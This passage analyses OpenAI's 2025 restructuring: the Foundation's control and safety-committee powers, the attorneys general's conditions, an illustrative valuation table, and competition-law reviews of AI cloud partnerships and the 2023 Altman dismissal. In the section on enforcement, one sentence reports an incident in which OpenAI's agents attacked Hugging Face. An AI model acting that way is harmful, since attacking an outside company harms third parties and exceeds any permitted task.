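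OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May that the bid was a sham meant to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising, and that even a genuine bid would be irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. They also accused the petitioners of attacking a conversion that nobody was planning. However, the petition predated the May reversal by almost four weeks, and its complaint about losing control fairly described the December plan.

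The lawyers were right that Musk's bid put a price on the whole charity, including its control of OpenAI, and not on an exchange of one set of financial rights for another. The bid is still a useful rough benchmark. A 26% stake would match his $97.4 billion offer if the whole company were worth about $375 billion. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth a third more than the offer, and the Foundation also kept control. But much of that margin came from timing. Obsolete had predicted in May that the nonprofit would get tens of billions, and attributes the higher figure to OpenAI's soaring valuation.

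Musk's motives also make the size of his bid hard to interpret. A rival may bid high to obstruct a competitor, or open low in the hope of a bargain. One refused offer from a company's main opponent in court is weak evidence of a fair price, so a reviewer would want bids from several buyers or an independent valuation.

OpenAI said it had obtained a valuation for the 2019 transfer to its for-profit arm. According to its lawyers, the nonprofit received a capped stake worth the fair market value of what it transferred, as well as the right to everything above the investors' caps. The petitioners claimed that all of the nonprofit's assets were in a charitable trust and that OpenAI had failed to protect them. OpenAI answered that the charity still owned its stakes, so nobody had diverted anything. That answer depends on the 2019 valuation, which a reviewer should read alongside the instructions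 the board gave the valuer.

### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day and announced a similar list of commitments. Both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the recapitalization, though strictly speaking neither approved it.

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds the stock. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but its holders generally cannot vote.) Both offices say the Foundation can also remove directors, but they describe only the appointment power as "sole". If other shareholders can remove directors too, even if only by a large majority, they could unseat a board that put safety ahead of revenue, although the Foundation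 would choose the replacements. The PBC's charter, which Obsolete has published, should show whether other shareholders have this power.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, and to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some issues of Class B stock, so a reader of the charter should check what Class B holders may vote on. The Foundation keeps these approval rights only while it holds Class N stock, which its own board can decide to give up.

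The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the PBC's board. A separate contract requires the PBC to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

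This is the Foundation's most concrete power, because the committee does not have to persuade the PBC's board. It is less clear whether a few part-time directors can use it well. The memorandum does not expressly oblige the Foundation to staff the committee properly, though *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, claims that it has this duty under the memorandum. The Foundation is entitled to reasonable help from the PBC's employees, but they would then be helping to check their own employer.

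On most questions, the PBC's directors, like those of any PBC, balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. Suppose the committee wanted three more months of testing for a model that would earn $5 billion in that time. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $5 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the shareholders' loss.

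The memorandum does not define a safety issue, however. Postponing a launch to run tests clearly is one, but a price cut that brings millions of new users to a poorly tested product could pass as a commercial decision. Directors could also bring revenue back into consideration by appealing to the mission. OpenAI's charter states that the organisation must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and its lawyers told Bonta that without more capital, companies with no charitable mission would overtake it. A director who believes this can argue for an early release without mentioning shareholders.

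The mission also needs checking. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The memorandum preserves the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the wording in the certificate matters more than the wording on a website or tax form.

The Foundation has a broad right of access. The PBC must provide research, models, staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and may not charge for them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter may attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information that reaches the PBC's board. These are good terms for a charity, but they will be of little use unless its directors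 ask difficult questions.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a headquarters outside the state. The period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of changes to the safety committee's authority, but no fixed number of days applies. The attorney general cannot veto any of these changes, but the notice gives the office time to go to court before a transaction closes, when a judge can still stop it easily. Bonta's office also meets the Foundation's directors twice a year and the PBC's senior staff every quarter.

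Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. But the only parties to the memorandum are his office and the nonprofit, so a donor, an employee or a member of the public cannot sue under it. It also sets no penalty for a breach. Delaware's announcement names no court or remedy, although under state law Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

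Enforcement therefore depends on two elected officials and their successors. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said that her office was willing to go to court. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California has since announced an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation is some sign of vigilance, but an office can open one under its general powers rather than the memorandum.

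### Whether OpenAI met the deadline for separate directors

When the recapitalization closed, the boards of the Foundation and the PBC were identical except for Kolter. Both attorneys general gave OpenAI one year, until 28 October 2026, to add at least one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI met the deadline seven weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was working as a government adviser. He also joined the safety committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he is not one of its directors.

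The California memorandum calls for at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the word "current" is slightly ambiguous. If it meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer like Christiano would not count. It more naturally means someone who is a director when the deadline arrives, and Delaware's announcement does not contain the word. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the requirement.

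The scorecard criticizes the OpenAI Foundation for having the bare minimum of directors who do not also sit on the company's board, two out of eleven. In July, the foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, so nine of its directors still sit on the board of the company they supervise. On an ordinary majority vote, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to agree with them to take a step such as replacing the PBC's directors.

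Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The memorandum also requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete argued in 2025 that four of the eight directors plausibly did not qualify, partly because three of them ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its work.

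### An illustrative valuation

Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. In the California memorandum, Bonta accepted the terms as financially fair based on information from OpenAI. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement contains a calculation, so outsiders have to do their own.

Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims of OpenAI's investors and employees total $500 billion, and let V be the total OpenAI eventually pays out to its owners, in billions of dollars. Under the caps, the charity receives V − 500, or nothing if V is below 500. With a 26% holding, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − 500 = 0.26V, which gives V = 500 ÷ 0.74, or about $676 billion.

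| Total paid out (V) | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion | gains $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion | gains $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion | none |
| $852 billion | $352 billion | $222 billion | loses $130 billion |
| $1,250 billion | $750 billion | $325 billion | loses $425 billion |
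| $5,000 billion | $4,500 billion | $1,300 billion | loses $3,200 billion |

The charity gains from the restructuring if OpenAI is valued below $676 billion and loses if it is valued above that. OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was about $500 billion, so the exchange seems excellent for the charity.

Even at October's price, the charity may have given up more than it received, because a valuation is a kind of average over good and bad futures, and the capped claim pays only in the good ones. Suppose OpenAI was equally likely to end up worth $240 billion or $760 billion. The average is $500 billion, so a 26% stake is worth $130 billion. The capped claim pays nothing in one case and $260 billion in the other, which also averages $130 billion. A wider range with the same average would make the capped claim worth more than the stake, and this range is narrow for a young company in such an unpredictable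 field.

Two later prices support the same conclusion, since both are above the break-even point. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that a $15 billion round in November valued it at $1.25 trillion, although onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) still described that round as under way on 4 December. A reviewer cannot fairly judge the directors' decision by prices nobody knew at the time, but these prices show how much the answer depends on the upper range of outcomes.

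The break-even point also depends on the assumed $500 billion of capped claims. It would have been about $338 billion, well below October's valuation, if the claims had totalled $250 billion, and about $1.35 trillion if they had totalled $1 trillion. Some caps, including Microsoft's, rose over time, so the right total depends on when the company pays out.

The example leaves out several facts that favour the caps. The nonprofit had its own capped stake from 2019, so it would have received something even where the example gives it nothing. Its 26% stake in the new structure also shrinks whenever OpenAI issues shares to others, and was probably nearer 22% after the March round. But new investors under the old structure would have added capped claims too, so dilution hurts the charity under either structure.

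The example also leaves out factors that favour the recapitalization. Under the caps, the charity would have had to wait, perhaps for decades, until investors had received their full returns, while the Foundation may be able to sell shares much sooner. The example also assumes that OpenAI would be equally valuable under either structure, which its lawyers denied. Suppose it would pay out $700 billion after the change but only $600 billion under the caps, because the caps would have deterred investors. The charity would then get $182 billion instead of $100 billion, even though $700 billion is above the break-even point.

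The example also leaves out the Foundation's warrant. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation gets additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Obsolete describes the condition as growth over the next 15 years, which might let the Foundation receive them earlier. OpenAI has not announced how many shares the Foundation could get. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. If they were worth $500 billion, the charity's loss in the last row of the table would fall from $3.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The warrant therefore returns some of the extreme gains that the caps had reserved for the charity, but probably not most of them.

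### The critics' case and the reply

Most critics accept that the Foundation's legal powers are substantial but argue that the people who hold those powers will not use them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, though its quick reversal supports Weissman's case.

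The nonprofit had also become very small. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when its staff moved to the for-profit arm. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, cautions in the same article that tax forms are a poor measure of whether OpenAI serves its mission, since its main charitable work could be the technology itself.

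The critics' best argument on value is that, as Obsolete points out, it makes little sense for investors to fight for the removal of a cap that nobody expects to reach. Altman gave a different explanation, writing that the caps had suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, and that with many competitors OpenAI needed "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Both could be true. Investors may dislike an unfamiliar security even if they never expect to reach its cap, but some of the later caps could plausibly have been reached, such as Microsoft's 2023 cap, which began at six times its investment.

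Some of the larger claims are weaker. Obsolete reports that Mowshowitz calls the recapitalization the greatest theft in human history and argues that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the company. A seller can expect a premium for giving up control, but the Foundation kept its control. It could claim compensation only to the extent that its control weakened, for instance because the PBC's directors must now balance shareholders' interests on everything except safety.

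OpenAI replies that the charity kept its authority and gained resources it could use. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on the Foundation's tax filing, reports that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity and rights (probably the warrant) to another $26.8 billion of shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

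The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent very little of its assets. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6% of its assets. It has also committed $25 billion without setting a date. Because it is not a private foundation, it is not bound by the American tax rule that private foundations distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, which for it would be more than $8 billion. Selling shares quickly could lower their price, and a charity that sells too many may weaken its influence over the company. Still, a reviewer who accepts a large holding as compensation should ask when the charity will be able to spend it.

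The attorneys general defended the outcome mainly on safety grounds. Jennings said that the structure puts safety and security first and that she had negotiated it over a long period. Some opponents partly agree. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, welcomed the safety committee's powers and the rule that safety decisions be based only on the mission. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the result was better than he had expected because the Foundation's directors owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

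The terms on control are far better than those of the December plan, and the remaining weakness is that nine people are supposed to supervise themselves. The public evidence does not establish that the charity received fair value, though publishing Moelis's analysis could resolve much of the doubt about the price. Obsolete also argues that the law required OpenAI to prove that the change would serve the mission better than the existing structure. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement contains that comparison.

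### Blue Cross of California

The petitioners compared OpenAI with the nonprofit health organisations that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The best-known case is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Because Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and kept the other shares, it at first avoided having to transfer the value of the business to charity. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and when the company converted fully in 1996, two new foundations received more than $3 billion in assets.

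OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, and because the actions the petitioners cited relied on a California statute about health facilities. The law does differ, but Blue Cross's situation in 1993 was closer to OpenAI's than this reply suggests, since Blue Cross also began by keeping a controlling stake in a for-profit subsidiary. The outcome changed because the state returned to the matter when the nonprofit was about to give up control.

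OpenAI would reach the same point if the Foundation ever proposed to give up its Class N stock. California would have 21 days' notice and could demand a full price for control and a charity independent of the company, both of which it obtained from Blue Cross. Robert Ross and Daniel Zingale, two of the outsiders OpenAI chose in 2025 to guide its charitable work, had held senior posts at The California Endowment, one of the two foundations that the Blue Cross conversion created.

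## Testing an investment against competition law

An investment can treat a charity fairly and still harm people outside the company, for example if a cloud provider uses its stake to keep an AI model away from rival clouds. Competition authorities exist to prevent this kind of harm. They ask three questions about a strategic investor:

1. Does the investment count as a merger? If it does, the authority can review it, and may block it or attach conditions.
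2. Do exclusive terms shut out rivals? They may break the law even if the investor owns no shares.
3. Do people connected with one competitor sit on the board of another?

An investor can pass one of these tests and still face a challenge under another. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside British merger control in 2025, but a lawsuit in California still challenges its exclusive terms.

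### When a minority stake counts as a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review an investment that gives the buyer far less than a majority of the votes. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing a proposal. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means holding most of the votes.

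When an investor moves up a level of control, the CMA can review the change as a new event. There is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so the CMA looks at how the investor and the company deal with each other in practice. If the company depends on the investor's supply contracts or loans, these can count as much as votes.

In 2024 the CMA had jurisdiction over an investment that gave the investor control only if the target also had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together accounted for at least 25% of the UK supply of some good or service. The CMA generally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the material facts became public, whichever is later.

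Section 7 of the US Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, even without proof of control, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment. Companies must report certain large deals before closing them, but buying non-voting shares generally does not trigger that duty. Amazon's and Google's lack of votes at Anthropic therefore limits their power over the company and also makes early scrutiny of their investments less likely.

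### Three partnerships, three closed cases

The CMA closed its cases on the three largest AI partnerships for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether any of them harmed competition.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Were the size tests met? | Why the case ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | No | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
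| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Turnover test failed, share of supply left open | Google lacked the lowest level of control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Left open | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

The CMA's decision on Amazon depended only on the size tests. According to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also tried several descriptions of what the two companies supplied and found none that gave them a combined share of 25%. It thought Amazon's computing supply, distribution agreement and right to be consulted could contribute to material influence, but did not need to decide whether they did.

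Amazon was entitled to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right appears in the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* but not in the full text. Such a right can discourage other bidders, who may not want to spend months preparing an offer that Amazon could then beat. An assessor should check whether Amazon kept this right after Anthropic's listing.

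The CMA might be able to review the same investment today. In January 2025 Britain raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic would have passed that in 2025 if about 3% of its $4.6 billion revenue came from the UK. A new test also lets the CMA review a deal if one company has a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK, even if the two companies sell different things. Amazon is one of the largest cloud providers in Britain, so a further increase in its influence over Anthropic could well qualify.

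The CMA did assess whether Google had influence over Anthropic. Its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no votes and no board seat, and that, as far as Anthropic knew, none of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees had worked at Google. Google could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors with different interests had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly on technical matters, and no agreement required Google's consent to Anthropic's commercial decisions.

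The CMA's 2024 decision on Google and Anthropic relied partly on Amazon being Anthropic's main cloud provider, but by October 2026 Anthropic's largest cloud commitment was the $114.5 billion it owed Google. Google may still lack material influence because Anthropic has other suppliers, but the 2024 decision is weak evidence of that now that the relationship has grown so much.

### Why Microsoft's influence fell short of control

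Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to review Microsoft's acquisition of that influence. The remaining issue was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, particularly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

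The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement, and OpenAI's executives and employees also pressed for Altman's return. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft, but helping to bring about his return does not show that Microsoft could dictate OpenAI's policy.

The evidence on computing was more troubling. Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with some companies on other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software maker whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the heavily redacted decision does not establish that Microsoft stopped it.

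OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used it. The later account should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI was planning its restructuring at the time and would have gained if Microsoft's rights were weaker. But the CMA also had internal documents from both companies, which pointed to a high degree of influence.

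OpenAI had still acted against Microsoft's interests on several occasions. It had raised money from new investors and obtained a large bank credit facility, and in January 2025 it won more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA gave particular weight to the January change, which came more than a year into its investigation. Loosening the contract therefore helped Microsoft avoid review, even though Microsoft had made no binding promise to keep the new terms.

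TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics suggested government pressure to favour economic growth may have guided the decision. The formal inquiry opened on 4 March and ended the next day, but the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the regulator had begun asking for comments in December 2023. The formal inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic was also short, at 26 days, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The short formal inquiry into Microsoft's deal is therefore poor evidence of political pressure, though such pressure remains possible.

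### How exclusive terms can shut out rivals

Foreclosure occurs when a company deprives its rivals of supplies or customers they need to compete. The CMA worried that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from other cloud providers and software makers. It also worried that a cloud provider unable to sell computing to OpenAI might struggle to grow, because OpenAI buys so much of it.

To assess foreclosure, an authority usually asks whether the investor can restrict access, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. A partial owner can profit from a restriction that would lose a full owner money. Suppose keeping a lab's models off a rival cloud costs the lab $1 billion of profit a year and earns the investor's own cloud $400 million from customers who switch. A full owner would lose $600 million overall, so it would keep the models on the rival cloud. An investor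 with a 27% stake would bear only $270 million of the lab's loss and gain $130 million overall.

A partial owner with a contractual right to block sales can have more reason to use that right than a full owner would. Microsoft's revenue share reduced this incentive, since Microsoft would also lose its cut of any OpenAI sale it blocked. An assessor should include both the stake and the revenue share when calculating the incentive to block sales.

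Exclusivity can also help competition. A cloud provider may refuse to build a supercomputer for one young customer unless it knows the customer will stay. The case for exclusivity is strongest while the provider is recovering the cost of the supercomputer, and weakens once the customer has outgrown it.

### What the American study found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the same three partnerships using Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions even when it is not investigating a violation. It sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic in January 2024. FTC staff put the total invested in the partnerships at more than $20 billion.

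The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes at least one partnership in which the developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on the investor's cloud. The developer also could not attract customers by offering substantially better models through its own service. Under such a parity clause, the developer can still sell directly but loses one of its best ways to win business from the cloud provider.

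The investors also learned a lot about companies they might compete with. One investor received weekly revenue trends and customer updates. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and a document described one partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model was competitive. Some agreements let one company's engineers work inside the other, and one respondent called these engineers the main means of transferring technical knowledge.

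The spending commitments carried little risk for one cloud provider, which noted that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. Some of the companies recognised that an investor might eventually acquire its partner outright, though others were less receptive to the idea. These documents show what the companies wanted from the partnerships and what some contracts permitted, but not that anyone used these contractual rights to harm a competitor.

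The FTC's staff identified three areas to watch: access to computing and engineers, the cost of changing cloud providers, and investors' access to sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or define a market in which to measure harm. They also anonymised much of the evidence, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a particular contract term came from.

Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, agreed with part of the report and dissented from another part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

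The study is also out of date, because the companies' submissions ended in September 2024. According to public sources at the time of the report, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $3 billion on Google's. By October 2026 the two commitments totalled $224.5 billion, about 32 times the earlier minimum. The staff's concern about switching costs has become more serious, though Anthropic still has some bargaining power because it uses several clouds.

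### Shared directors and board observers

An interlocking directorate exists when the same person serves as a director or senior officer of two competing companies. Section 8 of the US Clayton Act generally prohibits this, with exceptions for companies whose competing sales are small. The rule is unusually strict because a claimant need not prove that the shared director passed on a secret or raised a price.

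Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years and left OpenAI's in March 2023. For much of that time OpenAI had few products of its own, so the overlap between the two businesses may have been too small to matter. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 made them much more obvious competitors.

In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the OpenAI nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer usually sees the board's papers and hears its discussions, and that information may be all a competitor needs. In January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice argued in a filing in Musk's case that companies could not avoid Section 8 by using an observer.

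The FTC staff noted that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat, and that OpenAI planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. An assessor should therefore check information rights, joint engineering teams and regular executive meetings as well as the list of directors.

The risk of information passing between competing labs through a shared investor has become more important now that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Holding both investments does not create an interlocking directorate, but an Amazon employee who sees both labs' plans could tell one about the other's without sitting on either board. The usual safeguard is to assign the two relationships to separate teams and restrict what they can share.

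### Google's stakes in the search case

The strongest American attempt to separate a large technology company from its AI investments was part of the Google search case. After a federal judge held in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the Department of Justice asked him to order Google to sell its AI stakes, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise capital.

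The department dropped the request in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences, and instead sought advance notice of future AI investments. The court's remedies decision that September did not restrict Google's stake in Anthropic, but it barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app. A court may therefore restrict how an investor distributes its own AI products without deciding that its stake in another developer is lawful.

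### What remains of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's charitable claims failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, but his competition claims are still alive. Mondaq reports that they include claims under federal and California competition law, as well as false advertising. Musk and xAI make three main allegations about the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft:

- OpenAI restricted its investors from funding competitors.
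- Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.
- Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

The alleged investor restriction could be the most serious, because a new developer cannot buy chips without capital. Its wording matters, since a ban on funding rivals would be much harder to defend than a rule that an investor loses access to OpenAI's confidential plans if it backs a competitor. Microsoft and Nvidia both put money into Anthropic in late 2025 while they were investors in OpenAI, so any ban evidently did not stop every investor from funding a rival.

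Musk and xAI will probably have to define the market, show that OpenAI and Microsoft have power in it, and prove that the arrangements harmed both competition and xAI itself. Harm to xAI looks difficult to prove in the claim about computing, because xAI cannot easily argue that Microsoft's deal left it short of chips when it can rent out a large data centre to Anthropic. It might do better by showing that it lost investors or customers.

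In an order of 10 June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the remaining claims were viable given the "fierce competition" in AI. She did not dismiss the claims, because she considered the earlier written arguments inadequate and wanted fuller ones. Fierce competition among AI models makes it harder to prove that one developer dominates, but a particular exclusive contract could still have hurt competition between cloud providers.

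OpenAI has filed counterclaims accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with OpenAI's expected business. The counterclaims draw on Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. Musk and xAI denied the main accusations in their answer on 10 August 2026.

The judge's mediation order of 1 July requires each side to send representatives with full authority to settle. The mediator may tell the court only whether the mediation took place and whether it resolved the dispute. If mediation fails, he is to become a special master, a court-appointed official who would help narrow the antitrust issues and schedule the motions on them. After the August filings, Mondaq described the mediation and the lawsuit as both continuing, with no settlement and no ruling on whether the competition claims could succeed.

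The end of Microsoft's exclusivity in April 2026 weakens any request for an order to open up OpenAI's licence or its cloud sales, since the companies have already done so. It does not remove a claim for past harm, and American law allows successful antitrust claimants to recover three times their losses. It also does not affect the alleged limits on investors.

### Entrenching large companies or funding new ones

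Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the study, argued in the FTC announcement that these partnerships can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of important inputs and expose sensitive information. On this view, large cloud companies invest to make the most promising challengers depend on them. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, said instead that by investing in Anthropic the company was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI".

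Both arguments can be right, because they concern different markets. OpenAI and Anthropic are serious competitors to Google's Gemini models, and neither could have grown as quickly without money and chips from large technology companies. But their success also brings customers and very large computing contracts to the same few cloud providers. Competition among AI models could therefore increase while competition among cloud providers declines.

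The funding argument is stronger for the early investments than for the recent ones. In 2019, few investors would have given OpenAI $1 billion along with the computing it needed. In Anthropic's May 2026 round, large cloud companies supplied less than a quarter of the money. Anthropic could probably have found most of its recent money elsewhere, but replacing the cloud companies' chips would have been much harder. New developers without a cloud partner face the same shortage of chips, which supports Khan's concern about inputs.

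The April 2026 change removed the best evidence for entrenchment at OpenAI by giving rival cloud providers access to its models. But the immediate beneficiary was Amazon, another very large cloud provider, and Microsoft kept several of its privileges. Smaller providers will benefit only if OpenAI is willing to sell through them and they can afford the necessary chips.

The change has mixed implications for the argument that these investments fund new competitors. OpenAI used Microsoft's support to become large enough to negotiate an end to exclusivity, as supporters of these partnerships would hope. But Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI without an exclusive licence to its models, which suggests that a strategic investor does not always need one. Amazon did secure a narrower privilege as the only outside distributor of OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier. If that restriction remains and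 agents become the main way businesses use AI, authorities may have to investigate the same questions about Amazon that they once raised about Microsoft.

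## Removing a chief executive and handling conflicts of interest

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, when Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him. Within five days they took him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him agreed to leave. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this because a law firm reviewed the dismissal and several of the people involved later testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*.

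### From the dismissal to the settlement

OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal as chief executive on 17 November. The charity's board governed everything OpenAI did, so it could dismiss him without anyone else's consent. Its independent directors owned no equity in the company. The announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples.

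The board had six members, so outvoting Altman and Greg Brockman, its chairman, required all four of the others. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

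Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay as an employee, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned.

Sutskever recalled that the board also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

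In a message that Nadella (2023) published in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Altman wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and Brockman. On Monday, Jones (2023) reported in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that Nadella disliked surprises and expected OpenAI's governance to change. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, over 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft.

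The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Bret Taylor gave staff the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside review.

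### What the review and the testimony changed

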